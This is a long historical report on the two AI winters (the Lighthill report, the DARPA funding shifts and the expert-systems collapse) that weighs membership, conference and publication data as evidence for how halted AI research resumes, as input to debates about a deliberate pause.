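# AI winters as evidence on how halted AI research resumes

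## The two downturns and what they are asked to show

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, fall sharply after disappointment. Writers on the field's history usually name two. The first lasted from 1973 to about 1980 and began in Britain, where the main public funder of university science lost confidence in AI after a critical review by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. The second began about 1987, when the market collapsed for expert systems, which are programs that perform a narrow task using hand-written rules taken from human specialists.

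Some people now propose a deliberate pause, in which a company, a government or a group of states would halt AI development for safety. The two downturns are relevant to this proposal because few other episodes show AI research losing support and later regaining it, although nobody chose either downturn for safety.

### AI research around 1970

Around 1970, AI was a small field with a high reputation. Four of the first ten recipients of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, were AI specialists, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM. All four favoured symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. The rival approach, neural networks, had lost ground by then. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from data.

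The programs worked in very small worlds. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis, answered typed English questions about blocks on a simulated table. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue, as Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts.

Most of the money came from the US military. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, describes how the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (DARPA from the early 1970s), opened a computing office in 1962 and turned a set of small projects into a large programme. At MIT, one ARPA-backed project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and it gave most of that money to MIT and Stanford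 without formal competitive review. The arrangement suited the laboratories but left them vulnerable to cuts, because they needed expensive computers, had almost nothing to sell, and depended on a handful of officials.

The equivalent sponsor in Britain was the Science Research Council (SRC), which McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* called the main funding body for university science. An SRC grant had helped establish the country's most important AI department, at Edinburgh.

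### The first downturn

By the early 1970s the SRC was worried that British AI was not delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Applications for AI grants were also increasing. The council asked Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill described his assessment as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking with researchers. He accepted AI work tied to automation or to the study of the brain, and harshly criticized the rest.

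British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an overview attached to the online copy of the published debate (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Research continued during that time, but the next attempt at a major British programme came only in 1982.

In the United States, pressure came from Congress, which was uneasy during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities and restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. (The National Research Council dates this law, the Mansfield Amendment, to 1969; Communications of the ACM dates the legislation binding DARPA to 1973.) DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. Yet its AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", in the National Research Council's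 words. Officials did ask for more interim reports and more tangible results. Historians dispute whether the field as a whole shrank at all in these years.

### The second downturn

Expert systems revived AI funding. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, loaded them into a program that could chain rules together, and ran test cases. When the program made an error, the engineer traced the rules that had produced it and asked the specialist for a correction. The systems appealed to companies because specialists are scarce and expensive. Start-ups multiplied, and some sold costly workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project also led governments to spend more. In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion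 to it over ten years.

The market did not last. Customers found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and general-purpose workstations soon undercut the Lisp machines. DARPA's contractors struggled to meet their milestones, and the agency shifted its computing effort to high-performance numerical work such as weather modelling.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
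| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth brings AI's founders together on a $7,500 grant | National Research Council |
| 1962 | ARPA opens the office that becomes AI's largest funder | National Research Council |
| July 1972 | Lighthill finishes his survey | Lighthill and colleagues |
| Early 1973 | The SRC publishes it; a televised debate follows in June | Lighthill and colleagues |
| 1979 | Researchers found the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Communications of the ACM |
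| September 1982 | A British review meeting leads to new AI funding under the Alvey Programme | Lighthill and colleagues |
| 1983 | DARPA announces Strategic Computing | National Research Council |
| 1984 | A panel at the AAAI conference discusses an "AI Winter" | Communications of the ACM |
| End of 1987 | DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle | Communications of the ACM |
| 1991–1996 | DARPA's information sciences budget, which includes basic AI research, falls from $35 million to $22 million a year | National Research Council |
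| 2010s | Neural networks bring AI back to prominence | Communications of the ACM |

### Where the term "AI winter" comes from

The phrase "AI winter" appears in the transcript of a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened the session by sketching a worst case in which money for AI vanished, a condition "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase was already in use. He added that it had prompted someone to ask, as a joke, whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons. The image of winter came from the scientific debate over whether soot from a nuclear war would chill the planet. Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State, thought an "AI dusk" more likely.

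In 1984, at the height of a boom, people used the term for a future they feared. Within six years they were applying it to the present. In Sparck Jones and Lam, *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, the British commentator Martin Lam quoted a July 1990 Wall Street Journal report on the slump in the American AI industry, which included a newsletter's verdict, "We're in AI winter". Lam remarked that some people in Britain used the same phrase for the years after Lighthill. His remark complicates a claim in Communications of the ACM that the idea of a 1970s winter owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history, because the label predates the web, even if it may be weak history. By the time of Garvey (2018), *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, the term had become a general word for a period of decline, pessimism and low funding.

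### What a natural experiment needs

A natural experiment is an event outside the investigator's control that changes conditions for some groups and not others, which lets the investigator compare their outcomes. Suppose a ministry drew lots to decide which half of its universities would lose their AI grants. The draw is the shock, and the universities that keep their grants are the comparison group. They stand in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the other universities without the cut. The investigator also needs an outcome to measure in both halves before and after the cut, such as the number of active AI researchers.

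If the universities that lost grants go from 100 researchers to 60 while the others go from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of the cut is the first change minus the second, −40 − 20, or a loss of 60 researchers. The subtraction is meant to remove changes that affected both groups. It works only if the two groups would have changed by about the same amount without the cut, which drawing lots makes likely.

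The cuts were not random in either winter. The SRC commissioned its review because it was already disappointed, and Lighthill, in his contribution to Lighthill and colleagues, reported that most workers in the field admitted to disappointment too. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that the council gave the supposedly independent review a preliminary steer. At Edinburgh, internal conflict grew so serious that the university considered moving one research group out of the department, so the department might have declined even with its grants intact. The expert-systems bust poses the same problem, because the faults that drove customers away also made the technology a poor prospect for further research. In both cases, a simple before-and-after comparison will probably overstate the effect of the cut by including some decline that would have happened anyway.

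Parts of the shock came from outside the field and did not depend on whether AI was working. The Mansfield Amendment grew out of the politics of the Vietnam War, and general budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the retreat from Strategic Computing. But the amendment mostly changed what kind of work the military would fund, and the three leading laboratories kept most of their money. The 1970s shock that depended least on AI's performance was therefore mild, and it provides little evidence about a full stop.

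A comparison group is no easier to find. Lighthill's report led the US Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's own AI programme, so the United States of the 1970s is a poor guide to what would have happened in Britain without the report. South Korea looks like a better comparison for the second downturn, since its AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but it was building up a research base from a different starting point. Lam compared Britain with the American industry, which had no Lighthill and was still in trouble by 1990. He took this as evidence against the view that marvellous things were happening there while Britain remained under a blight. He also conceded that nobody can test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill. His concession is sounder than his comparison, because a commercial slump in 1990 is little evidence of what British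 laboratories might have done in 1975.

Research that continued elsewhere distorts the comparison in two ways. In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 40 lost researchers moved to the universities that kept their grants. The calculation still gives a loss of 60, although the field as a whole has lost only 20 people. Ideas also spread, which causes the opposite error. British groups restarting in 1982 could draw on a decade of American work, so their recovery may look easier than recovery from a worldwide halt would be.

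Computers also kept improving during both downturns. The workstations that ruined the Lisp-machine makers helped anyone still running AI programs. When performance rose after a winter, some of the gain came from cheaper computing that would have arrived regardless of AI budgets.

The last requirement, a measured outcome, is hard to meet. According to the National Research Council, US federal funding for AI, including Strategic Computing, rose every year from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Without Strategic Computing, it peaked at $165 million in 1987 and slipped to $159 million the next year. These budgets show little sign of a downturn by 1988. Head counts are also a weak measure, because the field was so small that a few departures could look like a trend. Karen Sparck Jones, replying to Lam, estimated that Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology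 as in AI.

### Three questions that can be measured

This report divides the question of how halted research resumes into three narrower questions, each with its own kind of record, because the evidence is too mixed to answer the broad question directly.

Researchers who lose a grant may move abroad, join a company, continue their work under another label or leave the subject. Only those who leave the subject are lost to a later restart. Peter Hart worked on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute until the ARPA money ran out. He then turned to expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services firm Schlumberger and co-founded a company in 1983. His case shows that a researcher could lose funding and stay in AI, but not how common this was, because the people who stayed are also the ones whose careers historians record.

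One question about the two downturns is what knowledge survived them. Papers and programs can be stored, but practical skill tends to be lost when the people who have it leave. Both can survive the end of a programme. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle in 1987, but work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later developments.

Recovery time here means the years from the start of a fall until a stated measure regains its earlier peak, so it can depend on the measure chosen. Wikipedia, as quoted in Communications of the ACM, dates the second winter to 1987–1993. A later column in the same magazine calls it a two-decade slump, partly because mentions of AI in English-language books in 2010 were below a third of their peak and still falling. AI-related patents in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, so this measure shows no fall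 to recover from, although changes in patent rules account for some of the rise.

### Why the answer matters for a deliberate pause

A pause in AI research keeps options open if the people who call it can later end it and the field is still able to work. A mistaken pause then mainly causes delay. But if the teams have scattered and nobody remembers how to run the old systems, formally ending the pause will not restore the research, and the pause will have closed an option it was meant to preserve. Continuing the research can also close options, if an AI system does irreversible damage. Anyone weighing a pause is therefore comparing two risks, and the AI winters offer evidence only on the risk that halted research cannot be restored.

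That evidence can also be awkward for supporters of a pause, because skilled people who stay close to the field make it easier both to restart research and to break the pause. In the winters, sponsors no longer wanted to pay for research, whereas under a deliberate pause many would still be willing but a rule would stop them. The winters are therefore a better guide to how skills and knowledge survive years of little funding than to how long a ban would last.

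## Head counts: membership, conference attendance and publications

Counts of people and papers are the most direct evidence of whether AI research stopped during the two downturns, and so whether there was a halt to resume from. The available counts for the 1970s rose. Counts fell after the boom of the 1980s, though some fell years after the market had collapsed, and conference attendance took about 25 years to recover.

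### Membership in the 1970s

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no first AI winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group that enthusiasts set up within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 1966. In the 1970s SIGART was the main venue for sharing news and research abstracts. It had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what most accounts treat as the worst years, it had 3,500.

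The annual growth rates work out as follows:

- 1969 to 1973: 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year
- 1973 to 1978: (3,500 / 1,241)^(1/5) − 1, or about 23% a year

On these figures, SIGART's membership grew faster after the Lighthill report. The speed-up is less certain than the growth, because Haigh gives the 1969 membership only as an approximate fraction of the 1973 membership. If SIGART had 550 members in 1969 rather than 620, the earlier growth rate would also be about 23%. However, membership did not decline after 1973 under any reasonable rounding.

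Some of the growth may have come from computing in general. AI was gaining ground within ACM, whose total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. But SIGART grew only a little faster than the number of new computer science graduates. According to Communications of the ACM, American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20% a year.

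In Communications of the ACM, Haigh also tracks how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in English-language books. Its frequency stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, usually remembered as a golden age, and then grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. Mentions of cybernetics and automata fell sharply in the same decade. Book mentions are weaker evidence than membership, since several of the books that mentioned AI in those years attacked it.

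Conference attendance would be a useful check, but there is little data on it for the 1970s. Reddy (2005), in *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*, recalled that the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI) was the only mechanism that brought AI researchers together in that decade. It met every two years from 1969, so even a complete series for the 1970s would have only five points. The 1977 meeting, at MIT, drew nearly 1,000 registrants, but the 1979 meeting was in Tokyo, and location affects who can afford to attend.

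### ARPA's turn to military relevance

One objection to Haigh is that SIGART members were not necessarily funded researchers. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin, quoted in Communications of the ACM, described American AI research as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer workers, and a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. The membership total combines all these groups. Losing 100 researchers would have been serious for the leading laboratories but would barely have affected the total, because SIGART gained about 2,260 members between 1973 and 1978.

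ARPA gave its large informal contracts to only a few institutions, so any losses from its change of policy would have fallen mainly on the most visible sites. The agency had close ties to the laboratories it favoured. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, had earlier taught at MIT. He gave MIT a great deal of money, rejoined its faculty to run the ARPA-funded project that included its AI group, and later returned to ARPA for a second term.

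After Congress restricted the agency to work with a direct military use, the National Science Foundation increasingly took over responsibility for basic research. The foundation was a civilian agency that had made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s. An AI laboratory that could not justify its work in military terms probably had no other sponsor of similar size.

Sources disagree on whether the restriction dates from 1969 or 1973, but SIGART's membership grew strongly after either date. It roughly doubled in the four years after 1969 and nearly tripled in the five years after 1973.

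Haigh argues that so many people nevertheless remember a winter because researchers from the elite laboratories, and their graduates, were the most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs. The 1977 IJCAI programme supports this explanation. Six of its nine invited papers came from Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy or people in Simon's line of students. These researchers could easily have recorded a few bad years at Stanford or MIT as a downturn across the whole field.

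Haigh's case is strong against the claim that the whole field shrank, but weaker against the narrower claim that ambitious, well-funded projects became harder to run, because neither of his series measures money or full-time research posts. He calls them a first step and names course enrolments, the number of researchers, conference attendance and publication counts as other ways to judge the decade. A single membership total can also hide a collapse in one country. British AI, for example, could have shrunk badly after Lighthill without slowing SIGART's growth.

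### AAAI's members and accounts after the boom

For the second downturn, the best records come from AAAI. Its first conference, in 1980, drew about 1,000 people, as AAAI later recalled. It had 8,651 members in early 1985 and reported about 13,000 in late 1990. Membership therefore rose by about half between 1985 and 1990, a period that includes the 1987 collapse of the expert-systems market.

AAAI's membership declined later. In March 1993 its new treasurer told the council that membership had been falling for two years, according to the published minutes (AAAI 1993). The minutes do not include a total, but the accounts printed with them allow a rough estimate. AAAI took in $446,031 in membership fees in 1992, when an ordinary member paid $40 a year, which is equivalent to about 11,150 full-price memberships. The true number could be higher because students paid half, or lower because foreign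 members and libraries paid more. The estimate is consistent with a moderate fall from 13,000, but not with a collapse.

The delay may partly reflect multi-year memberships. By 1992 AAAI sold three-year, five-year and lifetime memberships, so someone who lost interest in 1988 could still have been on the list in 1991.

AAAI's other income fell much faster than its fees. The table compares the accounts for 1989, from AAAI, with those for 1992, from AAAI.

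| Source of income | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | $470,651 | $446,031 | −5% |
| Conference technical programme | $714,624 | $464,521 | −35% |
| Conference exhibits | $515,600 | $273,000 | −47% |
| *AI Magazine* | $187,729 | $73,415 | −61% |
| Conference tutorials | $671,549 | $245,746 | −63% |

Conference income fell partly because the 1989 conference was IJCAI, a larger international event whose proceeds AAAI shared, while the 1992 conference was AAAI's own. The magazine's income did not depend on the joint conference, but it also fell by more than half. Fee income may understate the loss of members. An ordinary membership cost $25 in 1987, according to AAAI, and $40 in 1992. If some of that increase came after 1989, the number of members fell by more than 5%.

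The treasurer attributed the loss of exhibit revenue and the decline in magazine advertising to industry turning to other areas. After expenses, exhibits earned AAAI about $386,000 in 1989 and $11,000 in 1992. So companies withdrew quickly while most individual members stayed, at least for a few years. This suggests that research survived better than the word "winter" implies, although membership costs little and a person can keep it after moving to other work.

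### Conference attendance and the recovery time

Attendance gives a longer series. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered in the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. If "early 2010s" means 2010 to 2013, the recovery time is:

2010 − 1986 = 24 years, to 2013 − 1986 = 27 years

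Roughly 13 of those years were decline and the remaining 11 to 14 were recovery.

The date of the peak in attendance is slightly uncertain. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* (Stone 1987) puts attendance at the 1986 AAAI conference at about 5,100, and another figure for the same event is 5,400. AAAI reported more paid attendees in 1988, 5,588, but different counting rules could explain the gap. Including the 1,731 exhibitor staff and 185 journalists would raise the 1988 total to 7,504. The peak is also harder to date because AAAI held no conference of its own in years when IJCAI came to North America. Moving the peak from 1986 to 1988 would shorten the recovery by only two years.

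A more serious problem is who attended. In the 1988 survey of attendees, 14% described themselves as research scientists and 8% as deans, professors or teachers. That is about 1,230 people out of 5,588. Roughly a quarter of attendees gave no occupation that the survey listed, and if they resembled the others the number would be nearer 1,650. Most of the rest were engineers, managers, programmers and consultants. (A separate question about employers put 43% in research, education or consulting, but it did not separate the consultants.)

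This mix of attendees makes attendance a poor guide to the loss of research capacity. If 2,800 engineers and managers had stopped coming, attendance would have fallen by half even though every researcher was still at work. A large part of the fall after 1986 was almost certainly of this kind, since the exhibitors and their customers were leaving at the same time.

Communications of the ACM reports no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI faculty moved to other areas of computer science in large numbers. At the University of Manchester, where Haigh studied in the early 1990s, four AI faculty taught a specialised degree track, alongside postdoctoral researchers and funded doctoral students. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. A department in that position keeps its professors but trains fewer successors, so a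 count of established faculty would show the damage only years later.

The recovery is also hard to interpret, because the field was organised differently by the time attendance returned to its 1986 level. In the 1980s two general conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, dominated. By the early 2010s the community had spread across about a dozen specialised meetings, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. One of them, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 and by the 2010s was much larger than the AAAI conference.

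Statistical methods had also replaced hand-written rules, and neural networks were returning, mostly outside the laboratories that had led AI in the 1980s. Many of the people doing this work did not consider themselves part of AI. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee and found that few were interested.

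Figures from AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* are consistent with the dating of the recovery. Six of the seven largest AI conferences had 27,396 attendees in 2018, 3.76 times their combined attendance in 2011. This implies about 7,300 attendees in 2011, which is plausible for a field returning to its level of the mid-1980s, when AAAI's conference alone drew more than 5,000. After the recovery, attendance grew by 21% a year.

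Adding up attendance at a dozen specialised conferences makes double counting more likely. A researcher who works on robot vision may attend robotics, vision and machine learning meetings in the same year and be counted three times. The number of separate people may therefore have recovered later than attendance did. For the 1990s, the total can also be too low if it leaves out new specialist meetings that researchers attended instead of AAAI. AAAI sponsored an annual conference on data mining from 1995, which became independent in 1999.

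Regaining an old peak is also a low standard for a field that might otherwise have grown. At 3% a year, attendance would have doubled in the 24 years after 1986, so if it had only returned to its 1986 level by 2010, it would have been half what it could have been. Nobody knows how fast attendance would have grown without the bust, and the boom had probably raised it above a sustainable level.

The figure of about 25 years measures how long AI took to become as popular as it had been at the height of a commercial boom. A laboratory might need much less time to rebuild a team that has stopped work, so the figure is easy to misuse as an estimate of how long recovery from a pause would take.

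### What paper titles can show

Publications track research more closely than membership or conference attendance does. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, followed the rise and fall of expert systems by counting conference paper titles. Eight titles contained "expert" or "expert system" at the first AAAI conference in 1980, and nine did in 1982. Titles were an imperfect guide even then, since only four of the 23 papers in 1982 that described applications used the word "expert".

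In 1989 AAAI created a separate conference, Innovative Applications of AI (IAAI), which accepted only systems already in use. Senator's counts for its first eight years are below.

| Year | Papers at IAAI | Titles with "expert" | Titles with "knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
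| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The share of titles with "expert" fell from 29% in 1989–1991 to 19% in 1992–1996. This trend is weak because there were so few papers a year, and the yearly count can swing from eight to one and back to five. The total number of papers is more informative. It fell by almost half between 1989 and 1993, and AAAI council minutes published in 1993 confirm a significant drop in submissions. The organisers suspected that academic submission procedures did not suit people who build applications, so the drop may overstate the loss of working systems.

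Over the same years, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main AAAI conference. This is not enough to show that the research ended suddenly, because the new applications conference, which had opened in 1989, also took such papers. Researchers had also moved to related subjects, especially case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Senator notes that case-based reasoning dominated AAAI's 1990 conference.

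Relabelling makes title counts even harder to interpret. Senator describes AI winters as periods when research proposals avoid the term AI and use alternatives such as "decision support" or "optimization". Anyone searching titles for "AI" would count a researcher who continued the same work under another name as having left the field. Even in better times, groups disagreed about what belonged to AI. According to Communications of the ACM, ARPA classed its 1970s speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not think of its own speech recognition work as AI.

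Titles can exaggerate growth in the same way. Senator found one title mentioning large language models at AAAI's 2022 conference, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The number of people able to do the research cannot have grown 264-fold in three years, so many must have come from neighbouring subjects and brought their skills with them. Similarly, when a word vanishes from titles, the researchers who used it may have changed topic rather than left research.

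A more reliable publication count would track individual authors through the downturn, whatever they called their work. Unlike the series here, it could distinguish researchers who stopped publishing from those who kept publishing under a different label.

### South Korea

All of the figures so far come from American organisations or English-language books. Communications of the ACM warns that the decline in discussion of AI may not reflect experience outside the United States and Britain, and notes that South Korean AI research kept growing in the same years.

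South Korea's different starting point limits its use as a comparison group, because growth rates can mislead when one research system is much smaller than the other. A hypothetical country that publishes 10 AI papers one year and 20 the next doubles its output, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,010 adds the same number of papers but grows by 1%. This problem is typical of young research systems. South Korean output might have risen just as fast if the American market had never collapsed.

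The South Korean record better supports the simpler claim that AI research did not halt everywhere. A researcher who wanted to return to AI in the mid-1990s could read new papers and meet people who had never stopped working on it.

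## Archive study: British AI research after the Lighthill report

If AI research collapsed anywhere in the 1970s, it was most likely in Britain. Letters, committee papers and recollections from those years suggest a more complicated history than the usual story, in which Lighthill's report wrecked a thriving field. The leading British laboratory was in trouble before the report. Work there continued afterwards, and its best-known researchers changed employer or country but stayed in research.

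### Edinburgh before the report

In 1963 Donald Michie, then a reader in surgical science, set up a small research group in a flat in Edinburgh, according to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*. He had learned about computing as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park and come to believe people could build machines that think and learn. By 1966 he was director of a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception.

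The theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him from Cambridge in 1967. Longuet-Higgins had become interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. *Brain boxes*, by the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell, describes one of his early projects as a computer-assisted typewriter with rudimentary predictive text.

The founders wanted different things from AI. Longuet-Higgins saw it as a tool for understanding the brain. Michie wanted general principles for building intelligent machines. He ran large team projects in a style that James Fleck, in a 1982 study quoted by Agar, called "swashbuckling". He also helped launch a university company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language the department had developed.

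Gregory, who had chaired the department and handled much of its routine administration, left in 1970 after the Medical Research Council agreed to fund a laboratory for him at Bristol. His colleagues then disagreed about who should take over his administrative work, and they were also competing for computer time. Bushell gives both as causes of the quarrels that led the university to consider moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department. The department also had critics elsewhere in the university. Fleck attributes their hostility to the publicity AI attracted and, above all, to the department's staff doing mostly research while other departments carried heavy teaching loads.

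### How the SRC commissioned the report

Part of the argument was about computers. Edinburgh wanted the SRC to buy a PDP-10 (also called the DEC-10), the American machine that most AI researchers in the United States used. Sussex, the other main British centre, also wanted expensive American hardware. Bushell suggests the cost worried the council.

Lighthill's papers, which Agar used, date the main steps. Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. By February 1972 Lighthill was writing to Michie and to A. H. Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook could be particularly frank about Edinburgh because he was leaving. Lighthill reported working 39 full days, for which he charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. At five days a week this is just under eight weeks, which fits his description of two months' work.

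Agar found that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the review was less independent than the council claimed. But Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The council, which was worried about cost, had therefore chosen a reviewer who was already likely to be sceptical of basic AI research, so it is hard to tell how much difference the steer made.

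In spring 1972 there was also a plan for a group chaired by Flowers. It was to include Lighthill and five others, including Roger Needham of Cambridge and Stuart Sutherland of Sussex, who both later commented on the report in print. Nobody from Edinburgh was on the list.

Michie pointed out in Lighthill and colleagues that a long-range panel of the SRC's own computing committee, made up of computer professionals, had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Without Lighthill's report, British AI might therefore have received more money than before. Most of the damage from the report may have been lost growth, which is harder to find in an archive than a cancelled grant.

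### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. His categories, as he set them out in Lighthill and colleagues, were as follows.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Verdict in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people in specific tasks | Reading print, recognising speech, assembling products, working out chemical structures | Some respectable results, but fewer than researchers had hoped for |
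| B: the "bridge", or building robots | Mimic human abilities in a small artificial world, to help A and C | Coordinating a camera and a mechanical hand, playing chess, conversing about toy blocks | Deeply discouraging |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Build and test theories of the brain and mind | Models of the cerebellum, of visual memory and of language | Some respectable results, mainly of benefit to psychology |

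Lighthill argued that automation has more in common with control engineering than with brain science, and that brain science has more in common with psychology than with automation. Automation and brain science therefore belong to a single field only if a third kind of research connects them. Researchers justified robot-building, his category B, as that connection, on the grounds that its results would feed into both sides. Lighthill judged that it had not done so, and concluded that AI had no real unity. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years as each part moved closer to its own applications.

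Lighthill also gave a technical reason for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. A program that has n choices at each step and looks r steps ahead faces n^r possible paths. With ten choices, six steps give a million paths and ten steps give ten billion, so a faster computer can look only a little further ahead. He argued that programs escaped the problem only when people supplied them with detailed knowledge of the task. The best chess programs, which played at about the level of an English county club player, relied on a scoring formula built from human expertise. His example of success was DENDRAL, which used extensive knowledge of chemistry to infer chemical structures from laboratory measurements.

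Later developments supported this part of Lighthill's analysis more than his dismissal of category B. DENDRAL was an early expert system, and knowledge supplied by specialists became the basis of the boom that revived AI funding in the 1980s.

Lighthill left decisions on individual projects to the SRC's boards and committees. He made no costed recommendations and did not tell the council to stop funding anything, but he predicted that category B would lose prestige and then money, which amounted to a strong hint. The published text omits his specific comments on British research, so it does not show everything the SRC learned from him about particular laboratories.

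The boundaries of category B were also vague. Sutherland complained that he could not tell who Lighthill thought belonged in it. Michie noted that computer chess fell under B while a parcel-packing robot fell under A. A committee could often have classed the same project as B if it wanted to cut it, or as automation if it wanted to keep it.

Michie had himself divided the field in a very similar way to Lighthill. Agar found that in a mid-1960s study of British computing for the SRC, Michie pictured advanced computing and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bar with a question mark on it. Michie saw the bar as a channel of communication between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose department had the most to lose by it.

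### The replies

The SRC printed four responses alongside the report. They are useful evidence on the state of British AI before any cut, because they were written while the decision was still open.

Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology, gave the most thorough defence of the research that Lighthill had criticised. In Lighthill and colleagues, he proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which would aim to find out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not an animal or a factory uses them. He argued that this work had produced the programming languages that everyone else used and most of the new concepts in AI. If funders underfunded it, he warned, automation and brain modelling would run short of both ideas and trained people.

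Yet Sutherland thought little of what Britain was doing. Much of its basic AI work, he estimated, was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. The country's one postgraduate course, at Edinburgh, spent too much time on conventional mathematics and logic. He advised against spending a large sum at once, and gave £1 million as an example, because there were too few first-class researchers to use it. He wanted the SRC to send good students to the United States and bring them back, attract some Americans, and support a few capable individuals for five to seven years. (Sutherland's own university was Edinburgh's main rival, which may have coloured his view of the Edinburgh course.)

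Michie rejected the claim that British AI was doing badly, but because he had founded its oldest group, he left outside observers to make the case. His main complaint was about Lighthill's method. Lighthill had never asked leading Americans such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky for their opinions, he wrote, and had listed them in the report's acknowledgements only because he had read their work. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one, so omitting their opinions left a serious gap in a survey of the field. He also said that his group used robots to test theories of intelligence, as aeronautical engineers use wind tunnels to test theories of airflow.

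Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He argued that several techniques credited to AI had arisen elsewhere in computing and linguistics. He called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, and thought that refusing to fund any of them would be as disastrous as giving them privileged access to money.

Bushell places Longuet-Higgins firmly on Lighthill's side, but Longuet-Higgins's comments in Lighthill and colleagues are a little more mixed. He praised Lighthill's attack on the technological ambitions of AI, and called the work he valued "cognitive science", a term Bushell credits him with coining. But he objected that Lighthill gave too much weight to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He also had some sympathy with Sutherland's case for basic research, since seeing, listening and proving theorems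 all seemed to need the same ability to combine many kinds of knowledge at once.

American researchers responded after the report was published. In May 1973, Nils Nilsson and ten others at Stanford, MIT, the University of Southern California and the Stanford Research Institute wrote to Flowers, according to Agar's archival notes. McCarthy later wrote that most AI researchers would lose intellectual contact with Lighthill as soon as they took his three categories seriously.

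Two of the four British commentators therefore largely sided with Lighthill, and the strongest defender of basic AI research thought Britain had little first-class work of this kind. American opinion was much more hostile to the report, but the SRC was not accountable to Americans.

### What the SRC cut

Accounts of the report's consequences conflict. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, but according to the overview attached to Lighthill and colleagues, research continued. The University of Edinburgh divides its AI history into four periods of about ten years each, the first ending with the report's publication.

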